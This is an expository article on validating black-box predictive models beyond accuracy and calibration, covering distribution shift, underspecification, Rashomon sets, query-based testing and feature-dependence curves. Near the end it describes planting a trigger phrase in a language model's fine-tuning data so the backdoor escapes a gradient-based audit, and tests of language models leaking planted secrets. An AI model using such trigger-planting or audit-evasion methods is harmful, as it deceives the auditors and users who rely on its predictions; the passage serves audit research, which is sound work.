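# Validating black-box predictive models beyond accuracy and calibration: input dependence and behaviour off the training distribution

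## What accuracy and calibration measure

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns an estimate of something not yet known about it. A hospital's model might take a woman's age, blood results and ultrasound measurements and return the probability that her tumour is malignant, while a bank's might take an applicant's income and debts and return the probability of default. The facts are the inputs X, the unknown is the outcome Y, and the model is a function f, so f(x) is the prediction for a case with inputs x. In the simplest setting, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and f(x) is the estimated probability that Y is 1.

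Developers rarely write f by hand. They choose a flexible family of functions and have a computer search it for one that fits the training data, a set of past cases with known outcomes. A close fit to those cases proves little, because a flexible enough function can memorise them. *Risk Prediction Models for New Vertebral Fracture After Vertebral Augmentation*, a systematic review of models for elderly patients with spinal fractures, lists 22 studies that reported performance on their own training data, with scores as high as 0.990 out of 1. The reviewers advise great caution with those scores, since 13 studies had fewer than ten events for each variable. The standard remedy is to fit the model without some of the cases and then score it on those. These held-out cases come from the same source as the training data, with the same hospitals, years and machines.

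### Two kinds of black box

People call a model a black box for two quite different reasons, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates. Either the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again after release, is secret. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well, so the task itself does not seem to demand anything unreadable. A deep neural network with published weights is the opposite case. Anyone can download every number in it and still have no idea why it gave one patient 0.8 and another 0.3. (Burrell, whose scheme *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises, adds a further source of opacity, the reader's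 own lack of technical training.)

A contract or court order can end a model's secrecy, but a complex model may remain opaque even after its owner has handed over every file. In both situations, a tester can often still send the model inputs and observe its outputs. This is query access, or black-box access, which Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define as observing a system's behaviour on queries of the auditor's choice without examining its inner workings. They argue that auditors should get at least this much. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts it with white-box access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, which allows far closer scrutiny. Because testers with query access choose the inputs, they can try ones that no real patient has ever had, but the usual performance scores make no use of that freedom.

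### The scores on ten patients

Suppose a model gives ten patients the following probabilities of having a disease, and four of them turn out to have it.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Has the disease | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

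**Accuracy** is the share of patients whom the model puts in the right class. It needs a threshold, a probability at or above which a patient counts as high risk. With TP for true positives (ill and high risk), TN for true negatives (well and low risk) and N for the number of patients,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{N}.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, patients 1 to 4 are high risk, and three of them are ill. Five of the six low-risk patients are well, so accuracy is (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 leaves accuracy at 0.8 but changes the errors from one missed case and one false alarm to no missed cases and two false alarms, a difference most doctors would care about.

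**Discrimination** is how well the model ranks ill patients above well ones. The common measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also AUROC, or the c statistic). It has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Take every possible pair of one ill and one well patient, and count the share of pairs in which the ill patient has the higher probability:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i\ \text{ill}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{well}} \mathbf{1}(p_i > p_j),$$

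where $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of ill and well patients, and the term in the sum is 1 for a correctly ordered pair and 0 otherwise (by the usual convention a tie counts as half). Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Patient 3, who is well, outranks patients 4 and 6, who are ill, and patient 5 outranks patient 6. The other 21 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 21/24 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

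**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all patients who receive a prediction of 0.2, a fifth should turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other value:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The crudest check divides the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. The ten predictions sum to 4.3 and four patients are ill, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 4/4.3 = 0.93, a slight overestimate of risk. A finer check sorts patients into groups g by predicted risk and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. This is the expected calibration error:

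$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_g - \bar{y}_g \rvert.$$

The five highest predictions average 0.68 against an observed 0.60, and the five lowest average 0.18 against 0.20. The error is half of 0.08 plus half of 0.02, or 0.05. (Ten patients are enough for arithmetic and nothing else; early recommendations for real validation studies were at least 100 to 200 events.)

A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving all ten predictions leaves the AUC at 0.875, because their order does not change, but raises the observed-to-expected ratio to 1.86. Predicting 0.4 for every patient instead makes calibration perfect but lowers the AUC to 0.5.

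### What researchers report, and what they should

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough current guidance on these measures. It compares 32 measures on one real model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX was built on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the comparison used 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUC was 0.91. The observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, so the model's probabilities added up to only about 353 malignancies, a shortfall that the AUC does not show.

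Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the probabilities with a simple two-parameter adjustment. The ratio went to 1.00 and the AUC, which depends only on rank, stayed where it was. Accuracy at the recommended threshold of 10% fell, from 0.79 to 0.69. This looks absurd, since the probabilities had improved. The explanation is that higher probabilities pushed more women over the threshold, which caught a few more cancers and produced many more false alarms. Accuracy counts those two errors equally, whereas a 10% threshold implies that operating on a malignant tumour brings nine times as much benefit as an unnecessary advanced operation does harm. A measure that uses this weighting is net benefit,

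$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

with FP for false positives and t for the threshold. It barely moved (0.443 before, 0.444 after).

Accuracy can also mislead for models other than ADNEX. In a simulation where Van Calster and colleagues knew the true probabilities, a model that used those probabilities had an accuracy of 0.41 at the 10% threshold, while a deliberately distorted version reached 0.74. Statisticians call a measure improper when a wrong model can score better than the right one in expectation, and for this reason Van Calster and colleagues rate accuracy "inadvisable" in their guidance. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), lists what is essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit,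 and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

Published studies often omit calibration and net benefit. In *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, a review of models for cancer that has spread from the bowel to the liver, 70 studies reported an AUC, 30 (42.3%) did not report calibration, and only 12 included the decision curves that show net benefit. Researchers also disagree about how to evaluate models for rare outcomes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the common view that the AUC can hide important weaknesses when few patients have the event, and recommends adding the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many flagged patients are truly ill. Van Calster and colleagues reject that measure because it leaves out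 true negatives, the healthy people whom the model correctly does not flag. Their argument seems stronger for treatment decisions, where sparing healthy people unnecessary treatment matters as much as treating the ill.

Even the full set of four has a limit, however, and it would remain if every study reported all of them.

### Averages over one population

Accuracy is an average over patients. The AUC is an average over pairs of patients, and calibration compares averages among patients with similar predictions. All of them therefore depend on which patients are in the test set. Write P for the probability distribution that generates the test cases. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, express performance as an expected loss,

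$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big(\ell(f(X), Y)\big),$$

where ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. If a wrong classification costs 1 and a right one costs 0, this is one minus the accuracy.

If a model classifies 95% of patients under 70 correctly and 50% of older patients, its accuracy is 90.5% in a clinic where nine in ten patients are under 70. On a geriatric ward where only one in ten is under 70, its accuracy is 54.5%, even though the model and the disease are the same.

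The support of P is the region of input space where P produces data. A combination of values can fall outside the support even if each value is common on its own. For example, a hospital's records can contain many 30-year-olds and many dialysis patients but no 30-year-olds on dialysis. Cai and colleagues note that the expected loss at a particular x is well defined only if x is inside the support. Data from P can't be used to measure the model's accuracy outside the support, however large the sample.

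Distribution shift is any difference between P and the distribution of cases on which people later use the model. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model that predicted employment from West Virginia census data had 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sorts such differences by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y has changed.

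- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. The geriatric ward is an example.
- **Label shift** is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome, while the ill and the well each look as they did before. (*Prior probability shift* is another name, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses.)
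- **Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X) itself. After a new treatment protocol, for instance, patients with the same inputs may have different outcomes.

Label shift can make a model badly calibrated without changing its AUC. Suppose a finding on a scan appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of well ones. At a hospital where half of all patients are ill, Bayes' rule gives the probability of illness given the finding as 0.40/0.45, or 89%. At a hospital where 5% are ill, the probability is 0.04/0.135, or 30%. A model that learned the first probability will overstate the risk threefold for patients with the finding at the second hospital. Its AUC will be the same at both, because the AUC only compares ill patients with well ones, and the finding is equally common within each group at both hospitals. The categories of shift also overlap, since the change in P(Y) here changes P(Y|X) too.

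*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift. It is also the hardest to notice, because if P(X) has not changed, the new patients' inputs are distributed exactly like the old ones, and the problem shows only in their outcomes. Butler and colleagues consider simultaneous shifts the norm in healthcare. They describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the data, but this barely helps, because the hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

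### What the scores leave open

Accuracy, AUC and calibration error are calculated only from a model's predictions and the observed outcomes. A tester who has both can compute all three without querying the model or knowing what the inputs were. These metrics therefore leave open how the predictions depend on the inputs and how the model behaves off the training distribution.

Accuracy and calibration do not measure which inputs drive a model's predictions. Imagine that in a hospital's records a certain blood marker is high exactly when the patient is on a certain ward. A model that uses the marker and a model that uses the ward can then produce identical predictions, and so have the same accuracy, AUC and calibration. They would disagree about a patient with a high marker on another ward, but the records contain no such patient. Real inputs seldom match so perfectly, but strong correlation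 is enough, because the models then differ on only a few cases, which hardly change an average. Machine-learning researchers call this failure of the data to single out one model underspecification. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of models for sepsis after abdominal surgery, kept measures of feature importance separate from predictive performance.

A stricter standard, which Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, requires predictions to match observed frequencies for every combination of input values. They regard it as practically unachievable, and analysts make do with separate calibration plots for a few subgroups, such as women before and after the menopause.

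These scores also don't measure what the model does where there were no data. A function such as f returns a number for any input in the right format, including the 30-year-old on dialysis, and the number doesn't show whether it is a guess. Let g be a second model that equals f everywhere on the support of P but differs greatly outside it. Every score in this family is identical for f and g, and testing more patients from the original distribution would only make the estimate of their shared AUC more precise. External validation, a test on patients from another place or period, can separate the two models if the new patients fall where they differ.

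## Why models with the same test scores can behave differently

### Two models with identical scores

Two yes/no inputs are enough to put numbers on the problem of the blood marker and the ward. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease from chest scans. The sign S is 1 if the scan shows a certain shadow and 0 if it does not. The mark M is 1 if the scan has a small label printed in one corner. By some habit of the radiology department, the two always coincide in the hospital's records: every scan with the shadow has the label, and no other scan does. Half of the patients have the sign, and 80% of them have the disease, against 20% of the patients without it. Model A uses the sign and model B uses the mark:

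$$f_A = 0.2 + 0.6\,S, \qquad f_B = 0.2 + 0.6\,M.$$

| Sign | Mark | Share of the hospital's patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| no | no | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| yes | no | none | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| no | yes | none | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The models agree on the first two rows, the only ones with patients in them, so they have the same net benefit and the same value for every other held-out score. Both are perfectly calibrated and classify 80% of patients correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Both rank an ill patient above a well one in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and tie them in another 32%, which gives an AUC of 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

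Both models are then used at a second hospital, where the label appears on a random half of the scans and the shadow predicts illness as well as before. Model A still gets 80% right. Model B now does no better than chance, with an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.5. Half of the patients to whom it gives 0.8 are ill, and so are half of those to whom it gives 0.2, so its calibration error is 0.3.

A tester with query access can find this difference without data from the second hospital by giving both models one invented patient who has the sign but not the mark. Model A returns 0.8 and model B returns 0.2, which shows that the models differ even if nobody knows whether such a patient would be ill. To judge which answer is right, the tester needs outside knowledge, in this case that the printed mark has nothing to do with the disease.

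A and B are also just the two ends of a continuous family,

$$f_w = 0.2 + 0.6\,\big(wS + (1-w)M\big),$$

with w anywhere from 0 to 1. Every member makes the same predictions in the first hospital, so a procedure that only minimises error on its records has no basis for choosing one w over another. Incidental things, such as the starting values of the search, decide which one comes out. The same single query returns 0.2 + 0.6w and so reveals w exactly.

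### Many equally good models

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that different models can have about the same error. In 2001 Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, which is that a class of functions often contains a multitude of different equations with about the same minimum error. Breiman said that others had noticed the effect before him.

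Researchers now usually work with a Rashomon set. The definition in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) starts from a reference model $f_0$ that performs acceptably and collects every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error on the test data is within a tolerance ε of it:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \widehat{\text{err}}(f) \le \widehat{\text{err}}(f_0) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

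The choice of ε depends on the application. Models in the set can disagree substantially about individuals because they can have similar error rates while making different errors. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of cases if they never err on the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it makes decisions harder to defend. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that an applicant has grounds for complaint if one model refuses them a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. Earlier work it cites found that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

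Models A and B always give a patient in the first hospital the same class, but they base it on different features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. Counting disagreements on held-out data from that hospital would not reveal the difference, because the count would be zero.

Listing every model with the same test scores would expose differences in their behaviour, but this is rarely possible. Researchers can enumerate or represent the whole set for decision trees and generalised linear models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that this is intractable for most other model classes. Analysts have to sample or search the set in those cases.

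### Training the same model again

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention in machine learning to underspecification, which occurs when the data do not single out one model. They apply the term to a whole training pipeline, meaning the type of model, the data and the fitting procedure.

Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, infected people transmit the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people, I, then changes as

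$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta u I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where u is the share of the population that is still susceptible. In the first weeks u is close to 1, so I grows at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts from those weeks can determine only that difference. The pair β = 0.4, D = 5 fits them exactly as well as β = 0.25, D = 20, since both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The first pair implies a peak with 15% of the population infected at once and the second a peak with 48%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value for D determined which pair the fitting procedure found.

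Nobody can write down a deep neural network's equally good solutions in this way, so the team sampled them. They retrained the model in an existing pipeline several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. After confirming that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, they ran three kinds of stress test: performance within subgroups, performance on data shifted in a known way, and comparisons of matched inputs that differ in one respect. If the models differ more on a stress test than on held-out data, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour being tested. The team also checked whether these differences followed the small differences in held-out score, and whether they were larger than sampling noise.

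The results are clearest for the image classifiers. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and BiT is a larger one trained on far more data. The team tested both on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, on corrupted copies of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

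| Test set | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The spread in accuracy among the fifty ResNet-50 models is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones. But the drop in average accuracy matters more. Pixelation reduced the average from 75.9% to 19.7%, a much larger change than the standard deviation of 2.4 points among models tested on pixelated images. Underspecification explains why some models did better than others, but not why they all did badly. Picking the best-performing seed would not have produced a usable classifier of pixelated photographs.

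In the medical cases the differences are subtler and the samples smaller. Ten models for diabetic eye disease, identical except for the seed in the last stage of training, varied more in AUC on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of them had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different ones on the fifth, so good calibration on the familiar cameras did not predict good calibration on the new one. The evidence from ten skin-condition models is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within two skin types than overall, but for one type the variation was consistent with sampling noise (p = 0.29), and for the other the p-value was 0.03 in a test the researchers call exploratory.

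The kidney study most closely resembles the example of models A and B. The pipeline predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs, and their held-out scores (a normalised area under the precision–recall curve) all fell between 34.6 and 36.6. The team then edited the test records. They shifted every patient's data to another time of day, and in a second version also deleted the blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours in these data, so the predictions of a model that relied on the patient's physiology should hardly change. Performance fell, and the scores of the 15 versions spread further apart. The edits affected two networks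 that differed only in their seed to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients and times in each network. The team concede that the time of day carries some real information, because kidney function varies over the day. But a version trained without any timestamps matched the original's held-out performance, so relying on the time of day had not improved that score.

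Even linear models with similar test scores can behave differently. In one study, researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genes. Each model used a different selection from genetic variants so closely correlated that they are almost interchangeable. All the models did about equally well on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more among participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on the British participants would have been little better than choosing at random for the non-British participants.

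Some failures on new data have a different cause. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, some of which may not be recoverable from the rest of the image, so the model with the best held-out score has to use it, and retraining will reproduce the fault every time. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and fixing it requires different data or a different task. In an underspecified problem, a good model already exists among the equally accurate ones, but the requirement that would select it is missing. Adding that requirement should therefore reduce held-out accuracy little or not at all, which others can test.

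In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 prostate-cancer patients from 23 features. All else being equal, doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer's stage advances. A neural network and a boosted-tree model trained on the same data both broke this rule, and their curves of survival against stage looked quite different. When the team constrained the tree model to follow doctors' expectations, its performance did not suffer. Because the two models use different algorithms, comparing their curves does not isolate the effect of chance in training, whereas the retraining experiments do. The result for the constraints, however, is what D'Amour and colleagues predicted.

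If two training runs of one medical-imaging model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between two rival models is weaker evidence that one is better than it seems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for this variation between runs to the estimated probability of a false claim of superiority. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the finding to time series, where equally accurate models can forecast different trajectories. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), a summary of their work for a general audience, D'Amour and Heller concluded that held-out testing alone is not sufficient to ensure acceptable behaviour in medical applications.

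### The separation theorem

Retraining shows that models with equal scores often behave differently. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that this difference can be very large. Their theorem covers prediction-side certificates, their term for any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of inputs, outcomes and predictions, (X, Y, f(X)), when the inputs come from the test distribution P. These include accuracy, AUC, calibration error and conformal coverage, which is the share of cases in which a set of candidate answers contains the true one.

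They set against these a measure of how the model uses its inputs. For each input, take the average size of the slope of the model's score with respect to that input. The list of these slopes is the model's sensitivity profile, and its fidelity F is 1 minus the distance between this profile and that of a trusted reference. The theorem says that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½ there are two models f and f′, a test distribution P and a deployment distribution P′ such that

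1. every prediction-side certificate has the same value for f and f′ on P;
2. F(f) = 1, while F(f′) ≤ 1 − β;
3. on P′, the accuracy of f′ is at least γ below that of f.

The proof is short. Add to the data an input v that equals zero for every case in the support of P. Shakhovska and colleagues call it a dormant coordinate. Let f ignore v, and let f′ be the same model with a weight W on it, so that their scores s satisfy

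$$s_{f'}(x) = s_f(x) + W\,v(x).$$

The last term is zero on the support of P, so the two models make identical predictions there, which proves the first claim. For the second claim, their sensitivity profiles differ only in the entry for v, and a large enough W makes the distance between them at least β. For the third claim, let P′ contain some cases with v = 1. The score of f′ changes by W in those cases, which flips enough predictions to reduce accuracy by the required amount.

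Models A and B are an example of this. Let v = M − S, which is zero for every patient in the first hospital. Then $f_B = f_A + 0.6\,v$, and the patient with the sign but not the mark has v = −1.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on synthetic data with 12 features and a planted weight of 8. Both models had an accuracy of 0.824 and a calibration error of 0.0199, and their predictions were identical. When the dormant input became active, the altered model's accuracy fell to 0.409. A second theorem covers inputs that are almost dormant. For these, the two models' scores differ slightly, and the difference shrinks to zero as the input's variation does. The team states that the first theorem is an existence result and implies nothing about how often real models contain such an input, which has to be studied by experiment.

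### What query access changes

Shakhovska and colleagues argue from the theorem that when customers can reach a model only through a vendor's interface, certifying it against this kind of failure before deployment is not achievable "under the theorem's information constraints". They conclude that certification must be done with access to the model's internals, such as through an audit on the vendor's premises or with weights held in escrow.

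The proof covers only a tester who receives triples of input, outcome and prediction, with the inputs sampled from P, such as someone with a spreadsheet of past predictions. But a customer with query access can send any input the interface accepts, including ones with v = 1. In the numerical check, a single query would have been enough to see that setting v = 1 moves the score by 8, which turns a predicted probability of 0.5 into 0.9997.

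The fidelity measure is open to the same tester, because a slope is a property of the function and can be estimated from outside. If $e_j$ stands for a change in input j alone and h is a small number, then

$$\frac{s_f(x + h\,e_j) - s_f(x)}{h}$$

approximates the slope with respect to input j. With d inputs, d + 1 queries give the sensitivities at one patient, provided that the interface returns probabilities, from which the tester can recover the score. Shakhovska and colleagues draw their line between a model's behaviour and its structure. The theorem itself seems to support a different line, between behaviour on the support of P and behaviour off it. The slope along v depends on the model's values at points where v is not zero, all of which lie off the support.

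Their conclusion does hold for some systems. A tester has little choice of input when a sealed device accepts images only from its own camera, or when a vendor supplies only logs.

Access to the model's internals was not enough in the team's own experiments either. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare phrase in part of the training data. With enough planting, adding the phrase to a message could make the model predict wide forwarding nearly every time, while coverage on clean messages stayed at 0.88 to 0.90. The team report that a gradient-based audit run on clean messages also missed this effect, because none of those messages contained the phrase. In a similar attack on a linear model, the drift in the sensitivity profile rose with the strength of the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18. But the team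 use a limit of 0.20 elsewhere in the paper, so by that standard a model that the attacker could steer 88% of the time would have passed.

### The number of inputs to search

A tester who can choose any input may still miss the one that reveals a fault. Models A and B have only four possible inputs, so anyone can try them all. A model with 30 yes/no variables has about a billion possible inputs, which would take 12 days to test at a thousand queries per second. With 60 variables, it would take some 36 million years. A tester who knows nothing else about the model must try every input to prove that a fault is absent, because any untried input could contain it. Real auditors can try far fewer inputs, since they usually work within a query budget agreed with the platform beforehand, as *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out.

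Random sampling finds common faults and misses rare ones. If k of N possible inputs trigger the fault and the tester tries B of them at random, the probability of missing all k is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{N-k}{B}\Big/\binom{N}{B} \approx \left(1 - \frac{B}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

A random test of 256 out of 4,096 possible inputs misses a fault that affects 50 inputs about 4% of the time, one that affects ten inputs 52% of the time, and one that affects a single input 94% of the time. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) measured this on language models with planted secrets, using the responses to all 4,096 prompts in 30 cases where at least one prompt made the model leak its secret. A random 256 of those prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41% of the cases. The paper also proves that, even with a complete description of the model,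 deciding whether any prompt causes a leak is NP-complete in general. Every known method can therefore require a search that grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, although some restricted model designs allow a fast check.

A fault is harder to find when it depends on more inputs changing together. The dormant input of the separation theorem acts alone, so changing one input at a time will find it, in 100 queries for a model with 100 yes/no inputs. A fault that needs two inputs to change together is one of 4,950 pairs, and a fault that needs five is one of 75 million combinations. Knowledge of the setting narrows the search more than computing power does. D'Amour and colleagues exposed the kidney model's dependence on the time of day with two edits to the records, because they already knew that hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning.

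## Measuring how predictions depend on the inputs

A tester who has only model B and the first hospital's records can find out which input the model relies on by shuffling one column at a time. If the tester shuffles the marks, so that each patient keeps their own shadow and diagnosis but gets another patient's mark, model B's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Shuffling the shadows instead leaves it at 80%. Model A gives the opposite results. This method works even if the tester did not suspect the mark beforehand.

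Several measures of how predictions depend on the inputs are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a sample of cases and the model's outputs, usually obtained by querying the model. They differ mainly in which inputs they use for those queries, and most disputes about them are about whether those inputs should look like real cases.

### Permutation importance

Breiman proposed the shuffling test in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, define the importance of input j as the increase in loss that the shuffle causes. Averaged over N cases, it is

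$$\text{VI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i^{\pi,j}),\,y_i\big) - \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big],$$

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, as before, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is case i with its value of input j replaced by that of a randomly chosen case. The score answers the question of how much worse the predictions would be if input j carried no information about the case. If a wrong classification costs 1, the mark has an importance of 0.3 in model B and the sign has none. The shuffle is random, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, recommends repeating it and averaging.

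Permutation can miss dependence that a chosen query would reveal, because shuffling only recombines values already in the data. The dormant input v in the separation theorem is zero for every case, so shuffling it changes nothing, and its importance is exactly zero whatever weight the model puts on it. To test v = 1, a tester has to enter that value directly.

### Curves for a model with a hidden fault

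A single score does not show whether a prediction rises or falls with an input. For that, analysts plot curves, and a small example shows how much the choice of curve matters. Let x₁ and x₂ be two readings of the same quantity, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the data they never differ by more than 0.05, and every gap within that range is equally likely. The outcome is x₁, and the model is

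$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } |x_1-x_2|\le 0.2,\\ 10 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every prediction on the data is perfect and lies between 0 and 1. The value 10 never appears.

A **partial dependence** curve answers the question of what the model would predict on average if every case had the same value of input j. The tester overwrites that input in all the cases, queries the model and takes the mean:

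$$\text{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i^{x,j}\big),$$

where $x_i^{x,j}$ is case i with input j set to x. At x₁ = 0, only the fifth of cases with x₂ up to 0.2 are close enough for the model to return x₁, so the mean is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. At x₁ = 0.5, two fifths of the cases have x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, and the mean is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.2. The whole curve starts at 8, drops to about 6.1 at x₁ = 0.2, creeps up to 6.3 at 0.8 and climbs to 8.2 at the end. A reader who took it for the effect of x₁ on real cases would get the size wrong everywhere and the direction wrong at the low end.

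**Individual conditional expectation** curves, or ICE curves, leave out the averaging and show how the prediction for one case changes with one input:

$$\text{ICE}_{i,j}(x) = f\big(x_i^{x,j}\big).$$

The curve for a case with both readings at 0.5 is flat at 10 until x₁ reaches 0.3, follows x₁ up to 0.7, and then jumps back to 10. Partial dependence averages these curves, so it can also hide effects that run in opposite directions in different patients.

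**Accumulated local effects** (ALE) answer a different question, namely how the prediction changes when input j changes slightly in cases that really have that value of it. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for simulation models, gives the formula

$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\,X_j = z\right]dz \;-\; C,$$

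where z₀ is the low end of the range and C is a constant that makes the average zero. In practice, the tester cuts the range of x₁ into intervals and looks only at the cases inside each one. For every such case, the tester subtracts the prediction at the interval's lower edge from the prediction at its upper edge, with all other inputs left as they are. The averages of these differences, added up from left to right, make the curve. With ten intervals no reading moves more than 0.1, so the two readings stay within 0.15 of each other, the model never returns 10, and the curve has a slope of 1. That is the correct description of the model on the data.

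The slope depends on the width of the intervals, though. With four intervals, some cases move far enough to trigger the fault and the slope is 0.8, and with two intervals it is 0.4. The jumps to 10 at the upper and lower edges cancel out in the average, so nothing in the plot looks odd.

### The objection to shuffling correlated inputs

Partial dependence and permutation importance both change one reading while leaving the other fixed, so in the example they mostly query the model where there are no data. Shuffling either x₁ or x₂ increases the squared error by about 58, although x₂ has no influence on any prediction in the data. If the model returned x₁ everywhere, the increases would be 0.17 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

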